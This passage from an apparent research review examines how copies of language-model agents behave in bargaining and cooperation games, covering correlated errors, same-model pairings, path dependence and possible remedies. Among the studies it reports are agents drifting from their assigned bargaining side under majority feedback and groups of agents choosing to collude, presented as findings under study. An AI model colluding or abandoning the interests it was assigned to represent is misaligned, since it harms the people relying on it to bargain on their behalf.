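The copies could avoid the delay if they both expected the same side to concede first. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar convention in a game where two players want to choose the same event but prefer different ones. In one version, 11 of 12 pairings of different models settled mostly or entirely on the event preferred by the player in the first seat, whichever model that was. The models may have chosen that event because it was also listed first, but either way, models with different weights can share a convention.

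### Correlated errors

Suppose a company uses 100 agents in separate negotiations, and each agent's price differs from the best achievable price by an error with standard deviation s. If any two errors have correlation r, the average error over N agents has variance

s² · (r + (1 − r)/N)

With s = 10 and N = 100, the standard deviation of the average is 1 when r = 0, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. When r = 0.5, it is about 7.1, and adding more agents barely reduces it. Averaging the 100 agents then reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones.

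Copies' errors are correlated because part of each error comes from the model and is the same for every copy. The rest comes from the particular negotiation. When r = 0.5, each part has a variance of 50. The company doesn't know the shared part in advance, and it doesn't cancel out across copies. For example, if a model concedes 7 points too much after an insulting offer, all its copies will tend to do so, and an opponent who discovers this can exploit all of them.

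Using several models helps if errors are less correlated between models than within each one. Suppose half the 100 agents run on another model, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each model and 0.1 between the two. The standard deviation of the average then falls from 7.1 to about 5.5. These correlations are assumptions, and none of the studies described here measured them for bargaining agents.

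Some shared errors cancel out when copies of a model bargain with each other. Suppose the final price is halfway between the seller's target and the buyer's. If the model is too soft by 5 points in both roles, the seller aims 5 too low and the buyer 5 too high, so the price is unaffected. But if the model favours buyers, both targets may be 5 too low, which makes the price 5 too low as well. An experimenter who pairs only copies would notice the bias towards buyers but could miss the softness.

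### Same-model and mixed-model pairs

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli et al., 2025) studied nine language-model variants, along with simple fixed strategies and a baseline trained by reinforcement learning. The agents divided a set of items whose value differed between agents. The paper treated the choice of agent as a game, called a meta-game, in which each party picks an agent and receives that agent's average payoff against the other party's pick.

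An invented example shows why a meta-game needs results from mixed pairs. The table gives a party's average payoff.

| Agent sent | Other side sends a soft agent | Other side sends a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 50 | 30 |
| Tough | 65 | 15 |

The soft agent earns 50 against a copy of itself and the tough agent earns 15, so comparing only copies would make the soft agent look much better. But a party that expects to meet a soft agent can gain 15 points by sending a tough one. In the mixed equilibrium, each party sends a tough agent half the time and averages 40, and neither can gain by changing. One of the measures Smithline and colleagues used was regret, the amount a party could gain by switching agents.

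They found that OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o best balanced total gains with fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses that tests between copies might have missed in the Gemini and Claude models. All these models are now old. The analysis ranks agents but doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights, since a model may do badly against Tough just because Tough never concedes.

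In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues had already tested six models against copies of themselves and against other models. Liang and Xu did the same with newer models. In their same-model negotiations, buyers took on average 40 per cent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen figure could mean that Qwen models buy well or that they sell badly.

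Negotiations between different companies' leading models suggest that both are true. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the profit, the lowest share of the three models. It kept 9 per cent against its own copy, so it did even worse against a Qwen buyer than against the others. When two different models negotiated, swapping the buyer and seller changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points.

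A model that cooperates with its copies may also stop cooperating when it faces a different partner. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports that the larger models always cooperated with their copies and with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When any of them played an 8-billion-parameter model that usually defected, both sides ended up defecting.

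Training can produce a similar gap. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) found that, under one objective, self-play training made models better at reaching valid agreements with copies of themselves but no better against GPT-4. Under two other objectives, the gains carried over to play with people.

These comparisons combine the effect of sharing weights with differences in bargaining skill. To separate them for models A and B, an experimenter can calculate

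copy effect = (AA + BB)/2 − (AB + BA)/2

where each pair of letters is the average result with the first model as buyer and the second as seller. Each model fills each role equally often in both halves of the formula. If results depend only on how good each model is at buying and at selling, the copy effect is zero.

### Adding personas

*EpiAgent* (2026), a study of self-play training, contains enough data to try this calculation. It claims that language-model agents tend to converge on average strategies, but doesn't measure how similar its negotiators were. To vary them, the study gave each buyer and seller a private persona. Patient agents made small, slow concessions, urgent ones conceded quickly to get a deal, and balanced ones conceded gradually in response to the other side.

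Both sides ran on one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to guess the opponent's persona. The model earned a reward when its guess made the opponent's next message more predictable, as measured by the model itself. This is sensible in self-play because the same model also wrote the message. It may work less well against a model with different weights, and every opponent in the tests ran on Qwen2.5-3B or a version trained from it.

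Trained buyers got better prices by guessing the seller's persona. On a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable price and 1 is the target price, they averaged 0.160 against an untrained seller when they used their own guesses, 0.009 when they used a random persona instead, and 0.197 when the software gave them the correct one. Some path dependence is therefore reasonable when agents have personas, because an agent can learn from a refusal whether its opponent is patient or urgent.

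However, personas don't remove errors that come from the weights. In the earlier example, the error had two parts, one from the model and one from the negotiation, each with a variance of 50. If random personas add another 50 to the variance of the negotiation part, the correlation between agents' errors falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. But the standard deviation of the average error over 100 agents stays at about 7.1, because the model part has not changed.

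The copy effect can be calculated for two trained agents in *EpiAgent*. One guessed personas, and the other, ReAct+RL, learned from prices without that step. The table adds the buyer's and seller's average rewards.

| Buyer | ReAct+RL as seller | EpiAgent as seller |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct+RL | 0.261 | 0.345 |
| EpiAgent | 0.352 | 0.368 |

Same-model pairs averaged 0.31 and mixed pairs 0.35, so copies did slightly worse together. The difference is small compared with the variation in the scores, some of which had standard deviations of up to 0.07. These results show no sign that copies have an advantage, but the test is weak because it used two small models trained from the same starting point.

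### Telling agents that they face a copy

An agent may also behave differently if it believes its opponent is a copy of itself. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this in a public goods game instead of a negotiation. Two players received 10 points in each of 20 rounds and chose how many to contribute to a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each contributed point returned only 0.8 to the contributor, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But if both contributed everything, each got 16 instead of 10. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice therefore has a reason to contribute.

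Long and Teplica told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. In the first experiment, the description of the opponent changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B tended to contribute less to a supposed copy when their instructions favoured the common good, and more when their instructions favoured their own payoff. GPT-4o was in fact playing Sonnet 4, and Qwen3 was playing Llama 4 Maverick, so the differences came from what the models were told and not from playing a copy.

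The effect also depended on the set-up. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding models who they faced, no average difference exceeded 1.3 points, and many reversed. In a third experiment with four real copies, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it was told they were copies and instructed to favour the common good. In the first experiment, it contributed an average of 0.4 points less to a supposed copy when both players had those instructions.

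Telling an agent that its opponent is a copy could also help it negotiate, since it could estimate what the copy will accept by considering what it would accept itself. To measure the effect of shared weights alone, an experimenter should therefore describe the opponent the same way whether or not it is a copy.

### Responses to earlier rejections

None of these studies isolates how shared weights affect responses to earlier rejections. They mostly compare prices, shares or levels of cooperation. Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, describe a GPT-4 agent that planned to raise its ultimatum offer by 10 cents after any rejection. In the game they reproduce, its copy accepted all five offers, so the agent never used the rule. Ali had GPT-4.1 make new offers from 36 saved histories, but varied the advice given to the proposer, not the history, and used no other model.

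A single counteroffer can't show the effect of shared weights, because the weights can affect the bargaining only once the opponent replies to it. If the experimenter replays the same rejection and describes the opponent in the same way, the agent's context is identical whether or not the opponent is a copy, so its probabilities for the next offer are identical too.

A suitable experiment would replay a rejection to both sides and then let them bargain live in all four combinations of two models. It would also run the same remaining game without the rejection. Suppose same-model and mixed pairs both take 1.5 further rounds on average to finish without the rejection, but same-model pairs take 3 and mixed pairs take 2 after it. The gap between same-model and mixed pairs would have grown from zero to one round, which would be evidence that copies prolong each other's response to rejection. The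 experimenter would need to repeat this with many pairs of models, because one pair could differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to shared weights.

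## Effects on outcomes and stability in groups of agents

When agents bargain repeatedly, the effect of one rejected offer may last into later games. A simple model shows how long. Suppose each offer is a weighted average of a fixed target and the agent's previous offer, with weight b on the past:

offer = (1 − b) × target + b × previous offer

Each game then multiplies the offer's distance from the target by b. If a rejection pushes an offer 20 points off target, the distance after five games is 20 × b⁵, which is about 0.6 points when b = 0.5 and about 11.8 when b = 0.9. If b = 1, the agent repeats its last offer and the distance stays the same. If b exceeds 1, the distance grows until the offer reaches zero or the whole sum.

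The weight b matters even more when new disturbances keep occurring. If each offer shifts by a random amount with standard deviation s, offers eventually vary around the target with standard deviation s/√(1 − b²). That is 1.15s when b = 0.5 and 2.29s when b = 0.9.

We can add the other agents to the model by putting a weight c on the group's average previous offer and reducing the weight on the target to 1 − b − c. If all agents have the same target, each game multiplies the group's average deviation from it by b + c. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.4, a 20-point deviation shared by the whole group is still 11.8 points after five games, although each agent puts only half the weight on its own past. If only one agent in eight starts 20 points off, the group's average starts 2.5 points off and falls to about 1.5. A group therefore has more trouble correcting an error shared by copies of one AI model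 than an error made by one agent.

Even this version leaves out acceptance and rejection, learning, and changes in the target. It also has no tipping points, since a group with b + c below 1 returns to the same target from any starting point. None of the studies described below estimated these weights for bargaining agents.

### Similar totals from different bargaining

A group's total gain can look normal even if its members bargain in an unusual way. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for the bargaining game that updated probabilities about the other players. Each group had three players of the same type.

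Players started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. They took turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and could see every earlier proposal and trade. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o groups achieved 62 per cent of the largest total gain possible without making anyone worse off, and human groups 59 per cent. Across all versions, Bayesian groups achieved 74 to 80 per cent and Gemini groups 42 to 45 per cent.

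People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and their proposals were often refused.

The total doesn't show these differences because it doesn't depend on the price. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents each and another at 90, and both value green chips at 50. Moving ten blue chips to the second player raises the total by $7. If the buyer pays four green chips, the seller gains nothing and the buyer gains $7. If the buyer pays ten, the seller gains $3 and the buyer $4. Conceding too much could still cost an agent a lot of money against a tougher opponent, but Qian and colleagues never had different types of agent play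 each other.

The experiment doesn't show whether the language models' proposals depended on earlier rejections, since it did not compare their play in the same position after different histories. The Bayesian agents' proposals did depend on them, by design. These agents assume that a player accepts any immediately profitable trade. If a player refuses to give ten blue chips for five green ones, the agent infers that the player values blue chips at more than 25 cents each and plans its next proposal accordingly. Groups of these agents were the most successful in the study, and they were path dependent because rejections gave them useful information about other players' valuations.

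### When feedback rewards giving way

Agents can also learn from their record to abandon the side they were assigned. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had eight agents bargain over a single number, such as a price. They instructed some agents to push it up and the rest to push it down, in ratios from 1:7 to 7:1. In each of six rounds, every agent proposed a value, then scored the other proposals and commented on them. The number then moved by the average proposed change, with more weight on proposals that scored well. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent proposed a change in the wrong direction or no change.

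After each round, an agent learned how far the number had moved relative to the change it had proposed, on a scale from −1 to 1. This feedback favours siding with the majority. For example, suppose the number is 100, seven agents propose 90, and the only agent that should push it up proposes 110. With equal scores, the number falls by 7.5 and that agent's feedback is −0.75. If the agent proposes 95 instead, its feedback rises to 1, the maximum, even though the number falls further, by about 9.4.

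Violations were more common when one side was heavily outnumbered than in fairly balanced groups. They rose over the rounds for GPT-4.1-mini and the small Qwen3 model used as the base. Most of Qwen3's increase came right after the first round, while the GPT models often kept to their roles until about the third. A version of Qwen3 trained to prefer role-following answers kept a low violation rate throughout, so drift isn't inevitable when the record is visible.

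In Han and colleagues' explanation of the drift, an outnumbered agent gets negative feedback and tries something else. If a violation then earns positive feedback, that success stays in the agent's record and makes another violation more likely. Comments carry the majority's views to the minority, and an agent that changes sides can influence others with the same role. In some rounds, more agents committed violations than the minority had members, so some agents in the majority must have committed them too.

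The sequence is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish copying from agents learning the same lesson independently. Hiding the comments in some groups and replacing the feedback with random numbers in others would help. A violation may also be an ordinary concession rather than a betrayal, as when a seller stops raising its price. Because the number changes from round to round, later behaviour doesn't show how agents would respond to the same position reached through different histories.

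A second experiment by Han and colleagues shows a tipping point more clearly. Eight agents decided in each of three rounds whether to collude, and could see everyone's choices from earlier rounds. In one version, colluders gained 20 per cent if at least four agents colluded and lost 20 per cent otherwise, while the others kept what they had. An agent that maximises its expected gain should collude if collusion is more likely than not to succeed. With a threshold of four, that requires each of the other seven to collude with a probability above about 36 per cent, compared with about 64 per cent for a threshold of six.

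A group that starts above the tipping point has reason to move towards full collusion, and one that starts below it has reason to stop. The results broadly fit this account, as collusion spread when it needed only two or four participants and declined, often almost to nothing, when it needed six or eight. With a threshold of four, the untrained model began with 76.8 per cent colluding. Training against collusion cut this initial rate to 57.1 per cent with one method and 35.7 per cent with another, but the rates then climbed again. In one group, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. These agents used the record sensibly, because the others' past choices were good evidence of what they would do next.

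### Memory and power in human groups

In human groups, history can determine who holds power. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2019), in *Persistence of Power*, tested whether play is independent of history when the same people bargain repeatedly. Their 105 participants played in groups of three. One member proposed how to divide 200 tokens, and the proposal passed if two of the three supported it. After a rejection, the budget shrank by 20 per cent and a randomly chosen member made the next proposal. After a proposal passed, the group had a 70 per cent chance of dividing another 200 tokens.

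In one treatment, chance picked the first proposer for every new budget. In the other, the group voted on whether to keep the current proposer. If players ignore past events that don't affect the remaining game, theory predicts the same play in both treatments. If a proposal is rejected, 160 tokens remain, and each member can expect a third of them. The proposer would therefore offer about 53 to one randomly chosen member, keep 147 and give the third member nothing. When there is a vote, the other two would remove the proposer in the hope of getting the position.

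In experienced groups, by contrast, a vote on the proposer led to the same person proposing all of the first four budgets in 91.7 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent when chance decided. Proposers who formed a two-person coalition and stayed in power usually chose the same partner again. Average payoffs clustered around 0, 67 and 100 tokens per budget, because some members belonged to a lasting coalition and others were shut out.

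Participants also rewarded and punished each other. When chance made a previously excluded member the proposer, that person left the former proposer out of a two-person coalition 83.3 per cent of the time. Former partners who became proposers included the former proposer 81.8 per cent of the time. Random choice would have produced 50 per cent in both cases. The punishment rate was the same when groups voted on the proposer, but it rests on only six observations.

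This is strong evidence against history-independent play, but it is consistent with rational play. Suppose two members agree to take 100 tokens each from every budget, and there is a 70 per cent chance of another budget after each one. Future budgets are then worth an expected 100 × 0.7/0.3, or about 233 tokens, to each member. A proposer who takes 147 tokens instead gains 47 once but loses the 233 if the others remember and exclude the proposer permanently, so keeping the agreement is the better choice. Agranov and colleagues note that people come much closer to the history-independent prediction in one-shot bargaining, where a reputation has no later use.

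Participants could also chat before each proposal, and messages about fairness or private deals predicted which coalitions formed. Some of the stability may therefore have come from explicit agreements rather than reactions to earlier divisions.

### Early proposals and shared conventions

The order of events can affect a market even when nobody has rejected anything. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents contacted businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and seldom chose the third. A business's place in the search results had little effect on the choices of the leading models of the time.

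Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then compete on speed instead of price or quality. Customers who accept the first proposal lose only to the extent that later ones are better. The finding concerns the order in which proposals arrive, not rejected offers, and the agents had no earlier dealings to learn from.

Groups can also develop a bias that no member shows alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), 24 copies of a model played a naming game in random pairs. Both agents in a pair chose a name, and each gained 100 points if the names matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a group. The whole group still settled on one name.

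When the only names were Q and M, agents with no history chose them about equally often, but groups settled on M more often than on Q. The bias came from how the agents reacted to their history, so a test with an empty context would have missed it. After two failures in which a Llama 3.1 agent had played M and then Q, it chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. When it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

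Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival name. Overturning the convention took between 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the name. In one case, the group abandoned the weaker name without any such agents.

These results concern conventions rather than rejected offers. Following past choices is sensible when the aim is to match a partner, but not in a bargaining game with a unique equilibrium. Still, the results show that small asymmetries in how copies respond to a record can add up across a group.

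Larger groups don't necessarily dilute such effects. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also used a coordination game and found that interaction could strengthen the models' individual biases, override them or create new ones. The effect of group size was not proportional and differed between models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority's influence on agents' opinions stayed about the same or rose slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500. If bargaining agents behaved similarly, the weight c would not shrink in a larger market.

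### Remedies and their costs

Clearing the context and any stored notes between games is the simplest way to stop an old rejection from affecting a new offer, but it makes cheating safer. Suppose a buyer pays 60 in advance for something that is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40 to supply. An honest seller earns 20 per deal, while one who takes the money and delivers nothing earns 60. If there is a 70 per cent chance of each further deal, future honest trade is worth about 47 to the seller. That is more than the 40 gained by cheating, so the seller does better to deliver as long as the buyer would remember being cheated and stop buying. If the buyer's context is empty every time, the seller always earns more by cheating, and a buyer who understands this should not buy at all.

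But memory doesn't always help the group. In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, the lasting coalitions depended on memory. Players without memory would still have divided 200 tokens each time, and their payoffs would have evened out in the long run as proposers and partners changed. The spread of collusion in the experiment by Han and colleagues also depended on memory, though clearing the record would not have prevented the collusion already present in the first round.

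One compromise is to keep only a record of who last broke the agreement. Agranov and colleagues prove that players who care enough about the future can sustain any division of the budgets with this record alone. Software could delete old offers, along with any numbers an agent might anchor on. But someone would have to judge what counts as breaking an agreement, and a mistake could exclude an innocent agent for a long time. The proof also covers unfair divisions, so this record could sustain a harmful arrangement just as well as a good one.

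Another remedy is to pass on only the current state: the sum left, the deadline, the next proposer, the payoffs without a deal and any binding commitments. This works in games where nothing else matters. In the chip game, however, the current holdings would not show that a player had refused five green chips for ten blue ones, so the Bayesian agents could repeat proposals that had already failed. Whoever writes the summary could add that the player probably values blue chips at more than 25 cents, but that means interpreting the refusal, and the player may have been bluffing. Reputation raises the same problem, because a partner's record of cheating is relevant to the next deal even though it isn't part of the rules.

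Randomising the order of partners spreads the effects of a rejection more evenly but doesn't remove them. An agent that has just been refused may still treat its next partner worse, although that partner won't always be the same one. The marketplace software could hold all proposals until a deadline and show them in random order, but this would slow deals down. In the human experiment, average payoffs were roughly equal when chance chose the proposer, but excluded members still retaliated, and the type of coalition stayed the same from one budget to the next at least 87 per cent of the time.

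Random matching also weakens punishment. If the seller in the earlier example meets one of ten buyers at random, cheating one of them puts only a tenth of its future trade at risk, or about 4.7 instead of 47. Cheating is then profitable unless the buyers share their records.

Mixing models in a group should make errors less correlated, and it may keep one model's quirks from becoming the group's convention. Ashery and colleagues tested only groups of copies of one model, so their results don't show whether a mixed group would resist a bad convention or adopt whichever convention its least flexible members favour. Mixed groups may also take longer to agree.

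Agents may also disagree about what counts as cheating. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* found that earlier and smaller models tended to judge any refusal to cooperate as bad, while recent ones often approved of refusing to cooperate with someone who had behaved badly. Suppose agent A cheats and agent B then refuses to deal with A. An agent using the recent models' rule would still trade with B, but one using the older rule would treat B as another cheat and refuse. Others could then refuse to deal with that agent, so one offence could lead to a chain of punishments in a mixed group.

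No study described here compares these remedies in a bargaining game. An experimenter could give some groups the full record, some only the current state, some only the name of the last agent to break an agreement, and some nothing. In half the groups of each kind, the software would force one unusually low offer. The experimenter would measure stability by how long later offers take to match those in the undisturbed groups. To measure how well each kind of group protects itself, the experimenter would add an agent that breaks its agreements. Both measurements are necessary because a group with no memory might recover from the low offer at once and still have no defence against such an agent.
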